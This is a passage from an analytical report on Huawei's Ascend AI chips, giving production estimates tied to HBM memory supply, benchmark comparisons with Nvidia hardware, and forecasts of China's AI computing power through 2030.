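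Little of the 2026 increase in domestic HBM production will reach Huawei that year. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with domestic HBM by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

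### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI built its estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 by asking how many each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | no HBM, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

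For its 910C figure, Epoch AI starts with China's 13 million foreign memory stacks and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025, which used about 7.6 million stacks at a packaging yield of 80%. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory in 2025 would have let Huawei save some of its stockpile.

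The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The estimate takes unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors that allegedly sold HBM to China and converts the money into memory at an assumed $15 per GB. At that price, the memory in 80,000 950DTs would be worth only about $115 million, so a few undetected deals could change the count considerably. Wang and colleagues say the trade continues, with some intermediaries shipping partly assembled modules to China, where companies recover the HBM and put it on domestic chips.

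SemiAnalysis's forecast that Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 chips still looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's figure is 240,000. But a 950DT uses four stacks where a 910C uses eight, so Epoch AI's figure implies fewer Chinese stacks than SemiAnalysis predicted. Epoch AI also assumes a 96 GB version of the 950DT. If Huawei built only the 144 GB version, the same memory would be enough for about 160,000 chips.

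SemiAnalysis did not anticipate the 950PR. It had considered slower memory such as LPDDR but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Ten days later, Xu announced the 950PR, a prefill chip that can work with slower memory. The 950PR accounts for half of Epoch AI's total. The leftover stockpile accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two estimates, and SemiAnalysis had explicitly excluded smuggling from its forecast.

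Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 950PRs, a number taken from Huawei's own reported target rather than derived from LPDDR supply or SMIC's wafers. The *Wall Street Journal* was also reporting what Huawei expected to ship, so the agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

Xu has since given reasons to doubt that target. In September 2026 he told journalists that the supply of the 950PR was "not very big", according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). He said large-scale supply of machines with the 950DT would start at the end of the year or early in 2027. Huawei could therefore finish many of the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate in 2026 but not deliver them until 2027. Without any 950DTs, the estimate falls to 1.18 million, and a shortfall in the 950PR would lower it further. Deliveries in 2026 look more likely to be around 1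 million than 1.5 million.

The shortage of 950PRs is also hard to explain by a lack of HBM if Epoch AI is right that the chip doesn't use any, and 3,100 wafers a month shouldn't strain SMIC. Either SMIC's N+3 process has much less capacity or a much lower yield than these calculations assume, or the bottleneck is packaging or the 950PR's unusual memory. Epoch AI's forecasts for later years assume that HBM is the limit, and it acknowledges that they become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

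Even by Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. It puts Nvidia's sales at 4.5 million chips in 2025 and its production at 5.9 million in 2026, so Huawei's output would rise from 18% to 25% of Nvidia's.

### Checking the estimates against deployed systems

Huawei publishes one figure related to production, the number of its AI systems. In September 2025, Xu said customers had deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix 384 systems, according to China Business News' *Building the world's strongest computing power, Huawei's Xu Zhijun discusses chip progress* (2025). A year later, Huawei said more than 1,000 systems had been built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each holds 384 chips, the total rose from more than 115,000 chips to more than 384,000.

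This makes an output of 200,000 chips a year hard to believe. At that rate, Huawei would have made about 340,000 between January 2025 and mid-September 2026, fewer than these systems alone would contain. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Kessler's figure covered only 2025 and some of the systems could contain fewer than 384 chips.

The deployments don't show which of the higher estimates is right. Huawei could have installed 384,000 910Cs whether it made 300,000 of them in 2025, as Bloomberg's sources said, or 653,000, as Patel and colleagues estimated. It also sells the chip in smaller servers and uses some in its own cloud.

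Huawei probably doesn't have a large stock of finished chips it can't sell. Xu told journalists that Huawei didn't have enough capacity to meet demand even in China, and that it was sending only limited quantities abroad. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the 20% rise in the 950PR's price reported by Tom's Hardware supports his claim. Shipments should therefore follow production fairly closely, after a delay to assemble and install the systems.

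## Performance tests and forecasts of total computing power

### Single chips

The 950DT, Huawei's most capable chip of 2026, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 (1 PFLOPS in FP8, compared with 1.98). The two have similar memory bandwidth. The 950DT is much further behind Nvidia's newer B300, which Epoch AI puts at 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, 6.75 times the 950DT's 2 PFLOPS. The B300's memory bandwidth, 8 TB/s, is only double the 950DT's.

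The gap between Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for decoding. However, there is no authoritative price for the 950DT, and at $25,000 it would provide 20% less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

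These comparisons use specifications, but software determines how much of a chip's peak speed a customer gets. The 910C's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 79% of an H100's. The most widely repeated measurement is 60%, which Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference performance* attributes to researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. That figure applies to running models, not training them.

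The origin of the 60% figure is uncertain. The journalist Matthew Connatser quoted the same figure from a post on X by someone called Jin, who attributed it to developers' experience and added that hand-written code would do better. The figure is best treated as a rough early impression of the chip's performance with little tuning.

### How CloudMatrix 384 works and how fast it is

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them, a strategy Xu described to reporters in September 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025). CloudMatrix 384 has 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. Every server also contains seven switch chips, each linked to every one of 16 larger switches in separate racks. Data can therefore travel between any two servers through a single central switch.

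The links leaving each server can carry as much data as its chips can send, so all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at once (a "non-blocking" network). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one, and that communicating between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

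This suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, spread the model over 160 chips for decoding, with one expert on each of the chips' 320 dies. Each die then reads little from memory, but the chips must constantly exchange data, and on a slow network they would spend much of their time waiting for it.

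The table shows the speeds they measured for DeepSeek-R1, along with published results for the H100 and for the H800, its export version.

| Chip and set-up | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100 with the open-source program SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

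The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both stages. It also used its hardware better, processing 17% to 18% more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic. The abstract gives a higher prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second, but that is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts.

Zuo and colleagues did not run the Nvidia chips themselves, so the set-ups differ. In the decode test, for example, each 910C handled 96 requests at once and each H100 handled 128. Nvidia's software also keeps improving. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) found that software changes alone made Nvidia's B200 about 1.7 times faster on a newer DeepSeek model within six weeks.

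The 60% and 90% figures can both be right if most of the difference comes from tuning. Huawei's engineers rewrote the main operations for one model on one machine, and few customers could do the same. A 910C in ordinary use probably performs between the two figures.

### Comparing whole systems

Nvidia's closest equivalent to CloudMatrix 384 is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's system had almost double the 16-bit speed, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It also used 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times as much per unit of arithmetic. Those two power ratios imply that Huawei's system was about 1.6 times as fast, so "almost double" slightly overstates its advantage.

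Patel and colleagues thought the extra power mattered little in China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. A Chinese data centre that can get electricity but not Nvidia chips has much less reason to avoid such an inefficient machine than an American one that is short of electricity.

White House officials concluded in 2025 that CloudMatrix 384 performed on a par with the NVL72, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). That conclusion contributed to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, according to a person familiar with the deliberations cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). The chairman of the House Select Committee on China replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and that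 the total computing power a country can build matters more than the speed of one machine.

The officials' finding is plausible for a single machine, but the chairman's reply matters more for national output because Huawei is short of chips. A CloudMatrix 384 uses 3,072 stacks of HBM, the component in shortest supply, while an NVL72 uses 576. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that, even on very generous assumptions about production, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

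CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips and is harder to assess. Huawei can't build a non-blocking network that large. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, so data travelling between distant chips has to share links with other traffic. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 TB/s in each direction. A chip can send data into the network at that speed, but the data may arrive at a distant chip more slowly.

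Two measurements would show how good the SuperPoD's network is, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither. One is bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. The other is the bandwidth between individual pairs of chips. Each chip in an NVL72 can send 0.9 TB/s to the others in the rack at any time, but only 0.1 TB/s outside it. The SuperPoD could therefore be better for a job that needs hundreds of chips, if the software keeps most of the traffic local.

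### Ascend in use

The best-known attempt to train a leading model on Ascend chips failed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

In August 2026 Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, and said it had done all the pretraining on 910Bs (Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026)). A Huawei-led team also used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to Tom's Hardware. Post-training refines a pretrained model and usually takes much less computing than pretraining. Huawei took part in both projects, so they don't show that an outside company could train a large model on Ascend without Huawei's help.

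The evidence for inference is stronger. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

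Caching is much of the reason the wait was short. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the machines used 950DTs and had already stored the results for 97.2% of the input, which left about 2,800 new tokens to process in an average request. Each chip could process 26,030 new tokens per second, or 929,600 when DeepSeek included cached tokens. The test shows that the 950DT works well in a demanding commercial service, but it can't show how the chip compares with Nvidia's, because that would require running the same model with similar requests on both.

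Ascend chips run models using CANN, software that translates programs written in common AI frameworks into instructions for the chips, as CUDA does for Nvidia. Epoch AI considered CANN years behind CUDA, but in October 2026 Shan and Patel called Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

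Timing may explain part of the disagreement. On 30 September, after Epoch AI had written its assessment, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six programming tools and code libraries. Huawei had also opened parts of its compiler to outside developers, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 has hardware for the programming model that CUDA uses, so developers should find it easier to adapt code written for Nvidia chips.

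But software that is mature enough for DeepSeek, which has exceptional engineers and direct help from Huawei, can still be difficult for others to use. Shan and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 ran on Nvidia chips with standard open-source programs on the day of its release. On a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, it initially produced only one or two tokens per second per user. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within a month. Huawei could improve CANN just as quickly for a particular model, but its customers would still have to wait for those improvements.

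Huawei's sales are weaker evidence of quality. In September 2026, Xu cited Huawei's own data to say that Ascend had outsold Nvidia in China, according to a report in The Register relayed by ServerNews. The claim is plausible, since DIGITIMES reported in January, citing the brokerage Bernstein, that the two were already level (Li, *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*).

Chinese customers can't choose freely between Huawei and Nvidia chips. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and the Chinese government has kept Nvidia out even though the US cleared the H200 for sale there, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI says Chinese AI companies still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

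### From chips to computing power

Counting chips makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because an average Nvidia chip is much faster. Epoch AI therefore converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. A 950 comes to about 0.505 H100-equivalents and a 910C to about 0.79.

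Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 consists of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs:

**(1,070,000 × 0.505) + (430,000 × 0.79) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents**

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide 23 million H100-equivalents of computing power, an average of 3.9 each. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide 3.8% as much computing power. That figure is no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. If Huawei delivers none of its 950DTs until 2027, its total for 2026 falls to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

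H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, not memory, software or the connections between chips. Epoch AI thinks software makes Huawei's real share lower. The average 950 may also be slower than its specification. Shan and Patel found many variants with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, and concluded that Huawei sells imperfect dies and memory as lesser versions. But the measure undervalues Ascends used for decoding, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Counting only Ascends with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.4% of Nvidia's in memory bandwidth and about 0.5% in arithmetic.

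### The forecasts

McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, published his forecast in December 2025 as part of an argument for keeping the export controls. He assumed that Nvidia's production would grow by 50% a year, to about 10 million chips in 2027. He used two scenarios for Huawei.

| Scenario | Huawei's chips in 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2027 |
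|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | 1% |
| High | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

McGuire's high scenario has held up better so far. He considered its figure of 800,000 chips in 2025 very aggressive, but several later estimates are close to it. However, those estimates include slower 910Bs, while he assumed only 910Cs. For 2026, his high scenario puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

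He also assumed that every Ascend made in 2027 would be a 950. Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT, which is twice as fast, early that year. If it made the same number of chips, all 960DTs, the shares would double to 2% and 4%. But each chip would need twice the memory of a 950DT.

Epoch AI forecasts that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia will make nearly 100 million. It breaks the gap into two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

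**2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times**
**2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times**

Growing Chinese memory production would close most of the gap in HBM, but Huawei's chips would fall further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The 1% forecast understates what China can produce without foreign parts, because it leaves out chips that don't use HBM. In 2026, the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, and the 750,000 950PRs provide about 380,000. If the 950PR's memory is also Chinese, the two together come to 2.2% of Nvidia's output, compared with 0.5% for the 950DTs alone. The difference would last only if Huawei kept making chips like the 950PR.

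Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It reasons that the 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Ascend to come close to the peak speed of the B200, which arrived in late 2024.

### What could narrow the gap

Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's best chip in 2027 would be about 17.5 times faster than Huawei's. That implies an Nvidia chip with about 35 PFLOPS in FP4, compared with 2 PFLOPS for Huawei's 950. The roadmap Huawei announced later, in September 2026, suggests a smaller gap between individual chips. The same Nvidia chip would be about nine times faster than the 960DT, which has 4 PFLOPS, and a little over four times faster than the 960PR, which is inferred to have roughly 8.

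If Huawei launches the 960PR on time, in the third quarter of 2027, the chip will approach the B200's FP4 speed a little under three years after the B200 arrived, more than a year sooner than Epoch AI expected. The 960DT wouldn't raise Huawei's total computing power while HBM supply limits it, but the 960PR could if, like the 950PR, it doesn't need HBM.

Ascend's software may improve faster than its hardware. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so they have a strong incentive to get as much as they can out of Ascend chips. They also tend to publish their code, which Huawei and its other customers can reuse. Epoch AI thinks this could make Ascend's performance improve faster than the chips' specifications suggest, though it says the process is at an early stage.

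Memory supply should also keep growing after 2028. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes China will process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030 than in 2028, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's that year.

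Huawei plans to bring LogicFolding, its technique for stacking layers of logic, to Ascend chips in 2030, after trying it on phone chips. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads on the layers directly, and short vertical connections replace some of the long wires across a die. For its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed.

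Ascend chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because their dies are larger and hotter. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. About half of two-layer phone stacks would have two working dies, compared with about 1% of stacks made from the larger dies.

That comparison is probably too pessimistic for Ascend. At the same defect density, 35% of dies the size of the 950's would work, as would 12% of two-layer stacks. Huawei could avoid much of the remaining loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones. US export controls don't cover the machines needed for this. Cooling is a separate problem, since a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds.

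Nvidia will probably stack logic sooner than Huawei. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies from TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that this would give them nearly four times the transistor density of that year's Ascend 970.
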